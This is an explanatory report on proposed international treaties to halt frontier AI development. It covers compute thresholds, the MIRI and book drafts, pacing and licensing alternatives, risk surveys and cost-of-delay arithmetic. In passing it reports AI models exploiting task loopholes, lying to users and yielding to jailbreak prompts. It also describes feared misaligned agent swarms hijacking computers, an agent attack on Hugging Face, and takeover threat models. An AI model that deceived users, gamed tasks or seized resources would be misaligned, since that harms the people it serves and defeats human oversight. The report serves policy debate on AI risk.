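# "NotKillEveryoneism" treaties: proposals for a global agreement to halt frontier AI development

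## What the name means and which proposals it covers

AI notkilleveryoneism is a half-joking name for work to stop artificial intelligence from killing all humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), promoted the word after "AI safety" and "AI alignment" had stopped meaning what he wanted them to mean. Many people who share his fear doubt that researchers will learn to control artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before some company builds it. They want states to agree not to build it, and several of these people have drafted or outlined such agreements since 2023.

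No formal treaty named "notkilleveryoneism" appears to exist, and none of the main drafts has the word in its title. The closest match is the preamble to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, the signatory states declare themselves alarmed that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people". The nickname describes a motive for wanting such a treaty, but a government could join for other reasons, such as fear of a rival's AI, and would have the same obligations.

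### From "AI safety" to "notkilleveryoneism"

"AI safety" was the older term. According to a 2021 doctoral thesis by the researcher who wrote *Alignment and Safety Part One*, a memoir of the field's vocabulary, it had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future), but "AI alignment" had since become more popular. The word "safety" caused trouble because other people had a fair claim to it. Engineers used it for self-driving cars, and internet platforms already had "trust and safety" departments that dealt with pornography and harassment. Some in Yudkowsky's circle also disliked the goal it implied, since an AI that does nothing useful is perfectly safe.

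"Alignment", roughly the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want, sounded more specific than "safety". The LessWrong post *Resolved Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* reports that Yudkowsky and Ben Pace, who helps run that forum, told people in conversation that "alignment" was the preferred term. But a commenter who taught the subject to economics undergraduates found "safety" far clearer to newcomers. The meaning of "alignment" soon drifted too, as AI companies applied it to the work of making chatbots follow instructions. *Alignment and Safety Part One* describes a researcher who told its writer that he did alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff", though five years earlier he might have said the opposite.

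*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critic's essay, credits Yudkowsky with coining "notkilleveryoneism" because nobody else would want the word. It is hard to establish whether he invented it or adopted it from someone else, but he certainly campaigned for it. The word also fits his low standard for success. He has written that alignment has succeeded if there are any survivors at all, and that nearly all the practical difficulty lies in getting the chance of killing everyone below 100%.

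The term "notkilleveryoneism" had some use in 2023. In March, MIRI published a post on its site about "a class of AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the older term in brackets. Two months later, *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), a short personal blog post, suggested that people might need "social coordination" to manage the problem for a long time before anyone found a technical solution. This idea connects the term to the treaty proposals, although the post does not propose a treaty.

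The word did not spread far beyond newsletters and forums. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* reports that it failed to catch on among the people it was supposed to describe, who have no agreed name. Their opponents call them "doomers", which some of them find insulting and others have adopted for lack of a better name.

Some people resist the name because it is a joke. A more serious objection comes from people who take the danger seriously. Some of them expect that AIs that seized control would probably leave some humans alive, because the AIs might care about humans slightly or have something to gain by keeping them. One participant in a LessWrong discussion put the chance of literally everyone dying, given an AI takeover, at under one half, but still thought a billion deaths quite possible. On this view, the name describes an outcome that its users may not think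 the most likely, and a listener who learns this may feel misled. One could reply that the policy hardly changes if the toll is one billion. That seems right, but it is a weaker defense of the name than of the treaties.

Another complaint is that the word describes too modest a goal. Yudkowsky's colleagues have mostly wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and to do it well. They see a halt as a way for humanity to survive long enough to do that, which "notkilleveryoneism" does not convey.

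### Training, computing power and chips

The drafts rely on a few technical ideas. A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by running enormous quantities of data through the network and adjusting them after each batch. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns general patterns. Post-training then adapts it to particular tasks or improves its reasoning. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or operate a computer. Writing a clever prompt is part of inference because it doesn't change the parameters.

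Treaty drafters concentrate on training because new abilities come mostly from it, and because training a leading model takes a great deal of hardware in one place or tightly linked. But models can also improve without a large training run. An operator can let a model compute for longer on each problem, and a modest amount of post-training can add a lot to an existing model's abilities. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines post-training to include any further training of a model that predates the treaty, so the treaty still covers old models.

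Drafters measure the total work in a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second measures the speed of chips, and the standard for comparison is the H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia designed for AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, one chip would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand chips would need about twelve days. Real runs are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A limit on how many chips anyone may run unsupervised therefore also limits how large a training run they can finish in a reasonable time.

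Chips can perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so a developer could try to reduce its official FLOP count by switching number formats. The book's draft therefore counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

"AI chip" is a looser term. It covers graphics processors (GPUs) and other accelerators built for the arithmetic of neural networks, but no sharp line separates them from other advanced chips. The book's draft mostly avoids the need for one by using a cluster's total computing capacity. Inspectors must monitor any cluster whose chips could train or run AI and have a combined speed above the limit, whatever the manufacturer calls the chips.

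Superintelligence is harder to define than any of this. The everyday definition compares the AI with humans across all cognitive tasks. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines it as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that AI development that breaks its limits and lacks authorisation is an attempt to build ASI. In practice, the draft relies on measurable rules on computing power, and the definition of ASI explains their purpose.

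### What a treaty does

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. States become parties to it by consenting, usually by signing it and then ratifying it through their own constitutional procedures. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of the rules, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented.

Many treaties can work even if some countries stay out. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) probably kept the number of nuclear states down even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built bombs. A treaty against superintelligence can tolerate fewer holdouts if, as its supporters believe, one outsider's success could kill everybody. Article I of the book's draft therefore goes further than Article I of the NPT, in which nuclear powers promise not to help other countries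 get the bomb. Parties to the draft would promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop superintelligence development in countries that never joined, and those countries would lose access to AI chips. A country can also accept controls without joining a treaty. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

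Verification is how parties check on one another. It includes inspections by an international agency and what arms-control treaties call "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, intercepted signals and other remote sensing. Treaties often put the details outside the main text. Under the NPT, each country settles its inspection arrangements with the IAEA, which a separate agreement had created years earlier. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts everything into one document for convenience, but says that in practice several treaties would probably share the work.

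Amendment matters more for these treaties than for most, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same AI capability with less computing power. A computing limit that is cautious one year may be too lax a few years later, and ratifying each revision would take too long. Drafters therefore tend to put the numerical limits in annexes, which a governing body can revise through a simpler procedure.

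Anyone drafting a treaty to halt AI development has to decide whether a state may withdraw, and what happens to its chips if it does. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

### The main proposals

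Researchers and campaigners wrote the best-known proposals, and no government has endorsed any of them as a negotiating text. The earliest is the Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation, by a group around the forecaster Tolga Bilge. In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty for a global cap on computing (the "compute-cap draft" below). In 2024 Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a longer policy plan that includes an international agreement. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has argued for a conditional treaty, in which states commit now to a pause that begins only if their AI safety institutes (government bodies that test AI models) find the risk unacceptable.

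The most detailed text is "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence" (the MIRI draft), which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published in November 2025. The draft that accompanied the book came slightly earlier and has similar mechanisms, but its governing structure is a council of fifteen states, whereas the MIRI draft begins with the United States and China.

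| Proposal | Date | Author | Central obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | 2023 | Circle around Tolga Bilge | Limit the computing power used in training and cooperate on safety research |
| Compute-cap draft | November 2023 | Miotti and Wasil | Build no AI system above a set computing limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors | Prevent superintelligence for twenty years |
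| Conditional treaty | 2024–2025 | Existential Risk Observatory | Pause AI development once safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable |
| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | September 2025 | Companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Neither build ASI nor permit work that materially advances toward it |
| MIRI draft | November 2025 | Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta | Stop training above a set limit, and monitor chips and restrict research to keep it stopped |

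These proposals are unfinished as legal instruments. The book's draft states that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and it calls its numerical limits best guesses that need further study. It would be unfair to judge such a text as if a foreign ministry had formally proposed it, but a missing clause still matters if the scheme cannot work without it.

### Halt, pacing and red lines

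In this report, a halt is an internationally binding stop to AI development above a set threshold, with no fixed end date. The MIRI draft and the book's draft would both impose such a halt. People often confuse a halt with two other ideas that would require much less of AI companies.

One is pacing, which means slowing frontier development (work on the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) or pausing it briefly, without forbidding superintelligence. An example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that six months was far too little and that the moratorium should be indefinite and worldwide. The word "pace" became prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the subject.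 According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Amodei called for laboratories and countries to cooperate to pace the frontier, with more outside observers involved. Companies would still be working toward more powerful AI under such a scheme, but more slowly.

Pacing could also prepare for a halt. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* concedes that states might prefer smaller first steps that let AI research continue but keep the option of shutting it down later. It advises against this, arguing that the situation is already out of control and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

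The other idea is the red line, a prohibition on a particular use or behaviour of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It urged governments to agree on red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without human authorisation. A company could respect most such red lines and still keep training larger models.

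The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons shows how the two approaches differ. It bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it before such weapons were in wide use, so *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites it as a precedent for prohibiting a technology in advance. It also notes that the protocol's wording would not stop someone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. That gap is small for lasers, but an accident is exactly what the drafters fear with superintelligence, since nobody knows at what point development becomes irreversible. Article I of their draft therefore also forbids the work leading up to superintelligence.

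The categories partly overlap. A red line at superintelligence would amount to a halt if governments also banned the steps toward it. The conditional treaty permits development until its trigger is met. *A Narrow Path* proposes twenty years without superintelligence, so it is not strictly a halt, but it would last much longer than a six-month pause.

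## Whether a halt is the right remedy

Supporters of a halt think that every milder policy would leave the main danger in place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper that contains the MIRI draft, give the fullest version of the argument. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the compute-cap draft and runs the campaign group ControlAI, has published shorter versions. It comes to this:

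1. ASI may come soon.
2. Present methods do not give developers reliable control over what an AI pursues.
3. A failure to control ASI could not be undone.
4. One developer anywhere is enough to cause that failure.
5. So only a halt that binds everyone is sufficient.

### The premises and their critics

On timing, the argument requires only a serious chance that ASI will come soon. Scher and colleagues point out that in five years AI systems went from being unable to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions. They also cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. Once AIs do that research, they might go from human level to far beyond it in months or a few years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a halt but now agrees with much of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically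 faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

Some critics reject the idea of superintelligence altogether. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, blames the trouble on the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI. If he is right, the treaty would forbid something nobody can build, and the drafts' computing limits would also stop large models that are merely useful. Supporters reply that nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce dangerous abilities, so it is safer to stop early. This is a good answer to someone who is unsure about timing, but it won't persuade anyone as sceptical as Newport. Stopping early is also risky, because if a pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when they need it, as the philosopher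 Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

The most important disagreement is about whether AI can be controlled. As Scher and colleagues explain, nobody can write a goal into a model's parameters by hand or say with certainty why the model made a particular choice. They also argue from failures at easier problems. Despite developers' best efforts, users can still get forbidden outputs with carefully crafted prompts, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. This is good evidence that control is unreliable today, but weaker evidence that it will still be unreliable when ASI arrives, and they do not claim to defend that prediction fully.

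Amodei thinks control is achievable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the risks of AI are not fixed, and that developers can make them very small if they train models carefully, learn to see what is happening inside them, and hold back any that look wrong. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he believes control is achievable, or why his company would notice if it were not. This seems a fair criticism of the essay.

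Amodei's better argument is that researchers learn more about alignment from more capable models. He writes that a pause in 2023 made little sense because they could learn little from the models available then, whereas they can learn a lot from current ones. If the best safety research needs the most capable models, a halt would cut off the supply of new ones. A supporter of a halt could reply that the MIRI draft leaves today's models available, and that researchers still have much to learn from them. It is also risky to build a dangerous system in order to study it. Some companies hope that early human-level AIs will do the alignment research, but Scher and colleagues answer that an AI capable enough to solve alignment may be too capable to control. Nobody can settle this yet, since there are no superhuman systems to test.

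Critics of the third premise generally accept that extinction is permanent but doubt that the first serious failure would be that bad. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet through hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, with worse to follow if AI kept getting more powerful without safeguards. On this view, companies get warnings they can learn from, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. But a failure in a weak system may not reveal how a strong one would fail, and passing a safety test may not show that a system is safe. Bostrom models tests that can identify a "clearly terrible" system but can rarely tell a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one.

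Whether one developer controlling its AI is enough depends on what everyone else has. Amodei argues that well-directed AI would be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, are cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against, and that attackers may have a head start even where defenders eventually win. They call it overwhelmingly likely that at least one catastrophic technology will be too hard to defend against, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. Still, Amodei's defence only works if someone already has powerful AI under control, so his argument depends on his being right about control. Miotti adds, in an article for Persuasion, that even if a brilliant scientist solved alignment, nothing would make a rival company use the solution.

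For these reasons supporters do not ask one country to stop alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, an estimate they base on a 2025 comparison of countries by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Both figures measure how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader stopped, and the paper concedes that the distance from there to ASI is unclear. Followers may also find it easier to catch up than to push further, and Mowshowitz doubts that China would advance the frontier very far alone. Six months may therefore understate the delay from a lone pause, but the problem would still pass to whichever developer took the lead next.

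### What the risk estimates can show

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues argue that a halt is justified even for readers who are less pessimistic than they are. They write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they consider that high enough. Governments impose strict precautions on nuclear power, for example, to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

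The 10% roughly summarizes several collections of expert opinion. In one, a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". AI Impacts emailed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 2,800 answered, roughly 15% of those contacted, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The wording also mattered, since the share reached 51% on other questions on the same theme.

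The median answer was 5%, and 38% of respondents said at least 10%. "Around 10%" is closer to the mean, which a minority of very worried respondents pulls up. The question also assumed that someone had built AI able to outperform humans at every task, and it covered any extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

Individual estimates are even harder to compare because they refer to different events. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". They also quote Amodei, who has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. Both estimates cover more than the chance that everyone dies.

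These numbers are informed guesses, because there are no past cases to base them on, and they come from people whose expertise is in building AI rather than forecasting its effects. They are evidence against the claim that only cranks worry about extinction, but they don't measure how much a halt would reduce the risk. A government would need to know that to choose between a halt and a milder policy.

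### The rival remedies

Pacing is the alternative with the most support inside the industry. Amodei's September essay sets it out in three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
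- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wanted an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and thought alignment researchers could use that time to greatly reduce the risk. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

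In November he outlined legislation to go with the plan. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main proposals, including independent tests of models, government power to block unsafe ones, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

Miotti's reply to the September plan, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". This is an overstatement. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, say that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. The better objection is that pacing includes no plan for what to do if alignment is still unsolved after the extra year or two. Common Dreams collected more specific criticisms of the November proposals. Andrew Yoon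 of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval might only give companies official permission to continue.

Others distrust the people who would do the pacing. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects that companies that profit from AI should not alone decide how much risk society accepts. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* says OpenAI has switched between supporting and opposing regulation while staying on the same course. This distrust is a reason to write pacing into law, but it does not by itself show that a halt would be better.

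Amodei gives three objections to a halt in the November essay: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Mowshowitz notes that the first applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and he would like Amodei to say whether he'd want an indefinite pause that included everybody. If China were bound too, the first objection would become one about cheating, which is a question of verification, but the other two would remain.

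Licensing would let a company develop or release a powerful model only after it had satisfied a regulator. Anthropic moved in this direction in June 2026, when it called for binding audits of frontier models as Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Licensing would allow safe systems to go ahead, but Scher and colleagues object that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators". In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Amadori adds on behalf of ControlAI that the restrictions must be global and must cover development as well as deployment. Advocates of licensing could accept all this and have the regulator refuse every licence until a convincing test exists. Licensing would then become a halt within one country, and would need a treaty for the same reasons as any other national halt.

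A joint international project would bring the leading developers into a single programme, so that none of them had to cut corners to stay ahead. This addresses racing well, but a cooperative project that doesn't know how to control ASI could build a fatal one just as a company could. It would also have to keep outsiders from building their own, which requires many of the same measures as a halt. The two remedies may work in sequence, with the halt first. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt could be a globally monitored project that proceeds with due caution.

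Racing ahead under safeguards means building powerful AI first while holding rivals back, for instance by denying them chips. The case for it is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so the most careful developer should win. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump rejecting a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". But winning does no good if the winner cannot control what it has built. Holding rivals back may also make a later agreement harder. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* saw even Amodei's plan to slow down as an attempt to curb China's AI.

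### What a delay would cost

A strong objection to a long halt is that people are dying now whom advanced AI might save. As a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, that 8.2 billion people are alive, and that only their deaths count. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million preventable deaths, and extinction would kill 8.2 billion people. The expected number of lives saved by the delay would equal the number lost if it cut the chance of extinction by 30 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points.

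The answer is sensitive to the inputs.

| Assumptions | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, 30 million deaths prevented a year | 0.37 points |
| AI prevents only 5 million a year | 0.06 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, about 62 million a year | 0.76 points |
| 30 million a year, but the halt lasts twenty years | 7.3 points |
| One-year delay, 30 million a year, and 82 billion future people count equally | 0.03 points |

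Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the one-year figure to about 0.14 points, if each person saved by AI would gain 15 years and extinction would take 40 from the average person. If AI also cured ageing, the people who died during the delay would lose almost as many years as anyone else, and the figure would rise back toward 0.37.

A delay of a year or two is therefore easy to justify if it does anything substantial for safety. A twenty-year halt is much harder to justify on these terms. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would have to believe that the halt removes nearly three-quarters of it. At 5%, the survey's median, even a halt that removed the whole risk would lose more lives than it saved if it lasted more than about fourteen years. This difficulty does not arise for supporters who think ASI would almost certainly kill everyone, or for people who give weight to future generations.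 The deaths attributed to a halt also start only when the forbidden AI would have begun saving lives, and they exclude anyone whom permitted medical AI could save in the meantime. But the MIRI draft's claim that a 10% risk is enough to justify a halt of potentially decades depends on whose lives count and how quickly safety research makes progress.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He measures the trade-off in years of life, assuming that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. The limit is this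 high mainly because of the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years unless the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly. Moderately slow progress justifies the longest delays, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and useless if it is very slow. If the initial risk is extreme and safety research achieves almost nothing, never launching is best in the model. In a more elaborate version, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system, so the best policy is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. The MIRI draft would do nearly the opposite by stopping development before anyone has such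 a system.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive, and he says that its results do not by themselves support any policy. In the forum version, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion expects people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of speed, even though the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. Someone replied that ethics may be complicated enough to need study one part at a time. That is reasonable, but a treaty would have to deal with all the parts together, including the difference between humanity's interests and those of selfish actors. The model in the forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment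 risk* suggests that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Developers might then go ahead at a level of risk that is too high for everyone else.

All these calculations assume that delay makes AI safer, which it might not. Bostrom warns that a pause could drive work underground or into the military. It could also become a permanent ban, and the benefits of AI would be lost. Or chips and algorithms could keep improving while large training runs were forbidden, and AI would then advance suddenly when the pause ended. The MIRI draft partly prevents this by restricting research as well as training. But it lets monitored factories keep making AI chips, so the world could have far more computing power at the end of the halt than at the start. That matters less if states lift the halt after solving alignment,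 as Scher and colleagues intend. If the agreement collapses first, whoever resumes the race may have much more hardware than today's companies do and still not know how to control what they build.

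## Deciding what to forbid

A treaty to halt AI development has to forbid something that does not exist yet and that nobody could reliably recognise in advance. Inspectors could not enforce a clause such as "No state shall build superintelligence", because developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, which may be too late if the model is dangerous. Drafters therefore need a proxy for dangerous capability that someone can measure before training.

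Most proposals published since 2023 limit the amount of computing used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), according to a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). The limits ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a law article, says the main reason for using training compute is that it corresponds to a model's performance, though with occasional surprising leaps. A developer can also estimate the figure before a run starts, and inspectors can find and count chips more easily than they can track ideas.

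The range is wide because nobody knows how much training would produce ASI. AI companies have "scaling laws", formulas that predict from small experiments how well a large model will guess the next piece of text. But as MIRI explains in a defence of its own limits, it is hard to tie that score to abilities such as doing AI research. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI's researchers say that choosing a limit is like driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, and that the driver should brake.

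### Limits on training compute

The simplest draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), sets a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which states would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems for civilian or military purposes. Above a lower Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities.

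A separate clause forbids human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. It would cover dangerous systems whose training stayed under a FLOP limit. It is also the hardest clause to apply, because the draft defines human-level AI as AI that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". One government could argue that today's chatbots already meet this definition and another that no machine ever will, and the draft has no test for deciding whether a system meets it.

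The numbers have problems too. At its nominal speed, a single H100 chip performs 10^21 operations in about twelve days, so a small university group could come under rules meant for dangerous AI. The draft also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now train mostly with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so one could argue that hardly any of its work counts. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting FLOP as the book's draft does.

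The MIRI draft divides training into tiers:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computing before it starts, and wait for approval. It may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, training is illegal unless the activity has a special exemption.
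- Further training of a model that predates the agreement is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The middle tier is partly meant to give monitors information. They can test the models trained there, check whether the same amount of computing is producing more capable systems than before, and order a pause if a model worries them. The approved list is meant to keep new algorithms out of these training runs. Scher and colleagues set the bottom of the tier at 10^22 FLOP, high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Reaching it would take about a week on 16 H100s, the most anyone could run outside a monitored facility.

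The 10^23 FLOP limit is meant to stop companies from taking a powerful existing model and continuing to improve it. The limit is fairly tight, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shows. DeepSeek made R1 by further training its earlier model V3. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10^24. Even allowing for rounding, the extra training probably used several times what the limit would allow.

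The draft limits each training run but has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could try to split one large run into many small ones. This probably wouldn't defeat the limits, because inspectors could refuse to approve the larger pieces, and pieces below 10^22 FLOP would take a long time on 16 chips. A clause that counts all of a model's training toward the limits would close the gap.

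Both drafts would ban training at a scale companies have already passed. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the Strict Threshold, and gpt-oss-120B, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download, used about five times as much as the threshold. Outside estimates put Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the threshold. Existing laws set much higher thresholds than the treaty drafts, as this table shows.

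| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or model |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | Danger Threshold in the compute-cap draft |
| 10^22 | Monitored Threshold in the MIRI draft |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft's limit on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 | Moratorium Threshold in the compute-cap draft and Strict Threshold in the MIRI draft |
| about 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| about 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 | European Union's line for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
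| 10^26 | California's line for a "frontier model" |
| about 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 |

A commenter on MIRI's explanation warned that officials may dismiss a limit so far below what any regulator calls frontier AI. But the thresholds in the European and Californian laws identify companies that must assess and report risks, and those companies can continue their work. A treaty meant to prevent ASI needs a margin for error. Scher and colleagues also point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of their existing large warships.

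MIRI calls the 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble that nobody could train ASI with that much computing and the algorithms available when the agreement starts. The Monitored Threshold is a second gamble that 10^22 FLOP would not be enough even with whatever algorithms people develop illegally afterwards.

Some proposals would let one international laboratory exceed the compute limit. The Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation reserves work above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and bans all runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This exemption seems hard to justify, because if runs above the limit are known to be safe, other countries will want to do them too, and if they aren't known to be safe, a joint laboratory is no safer than a company. Scholefield and colleagues propose no such exemption.

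### How fast better algorithms wear a limit down

Treaties have capped quantities before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons. Unlike that limit, a fixed cap on training compute would become less effective over time, because the same 10^24 FLOP produces a better model every year.

Suppose that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a run at a fixed limit can do what would have taken *g*^*t* times as much computing at the start. This multiple reaches ten after log 10 / log *g* years. The table applies this to several rates. Its last column shows when a run at the Strict Threshold would match a run of Grok 4's size that used the starting year's algorithms.

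| Yearly improvement | Limit worth 10 times as much after | 10^24 FLOP worth 5 × 10^26 after |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 years | 9.0 years |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 10x | 1.0 year | 2.7 years |
| 16x | 10 months | 2.2 years |
| 60x | 7 months | 1.5 years |

Researchers disagree about which row is closest. The MIRI draft assumes 3x, based on a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of about 3x or 4x. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the true figure may be 10x or more, and notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

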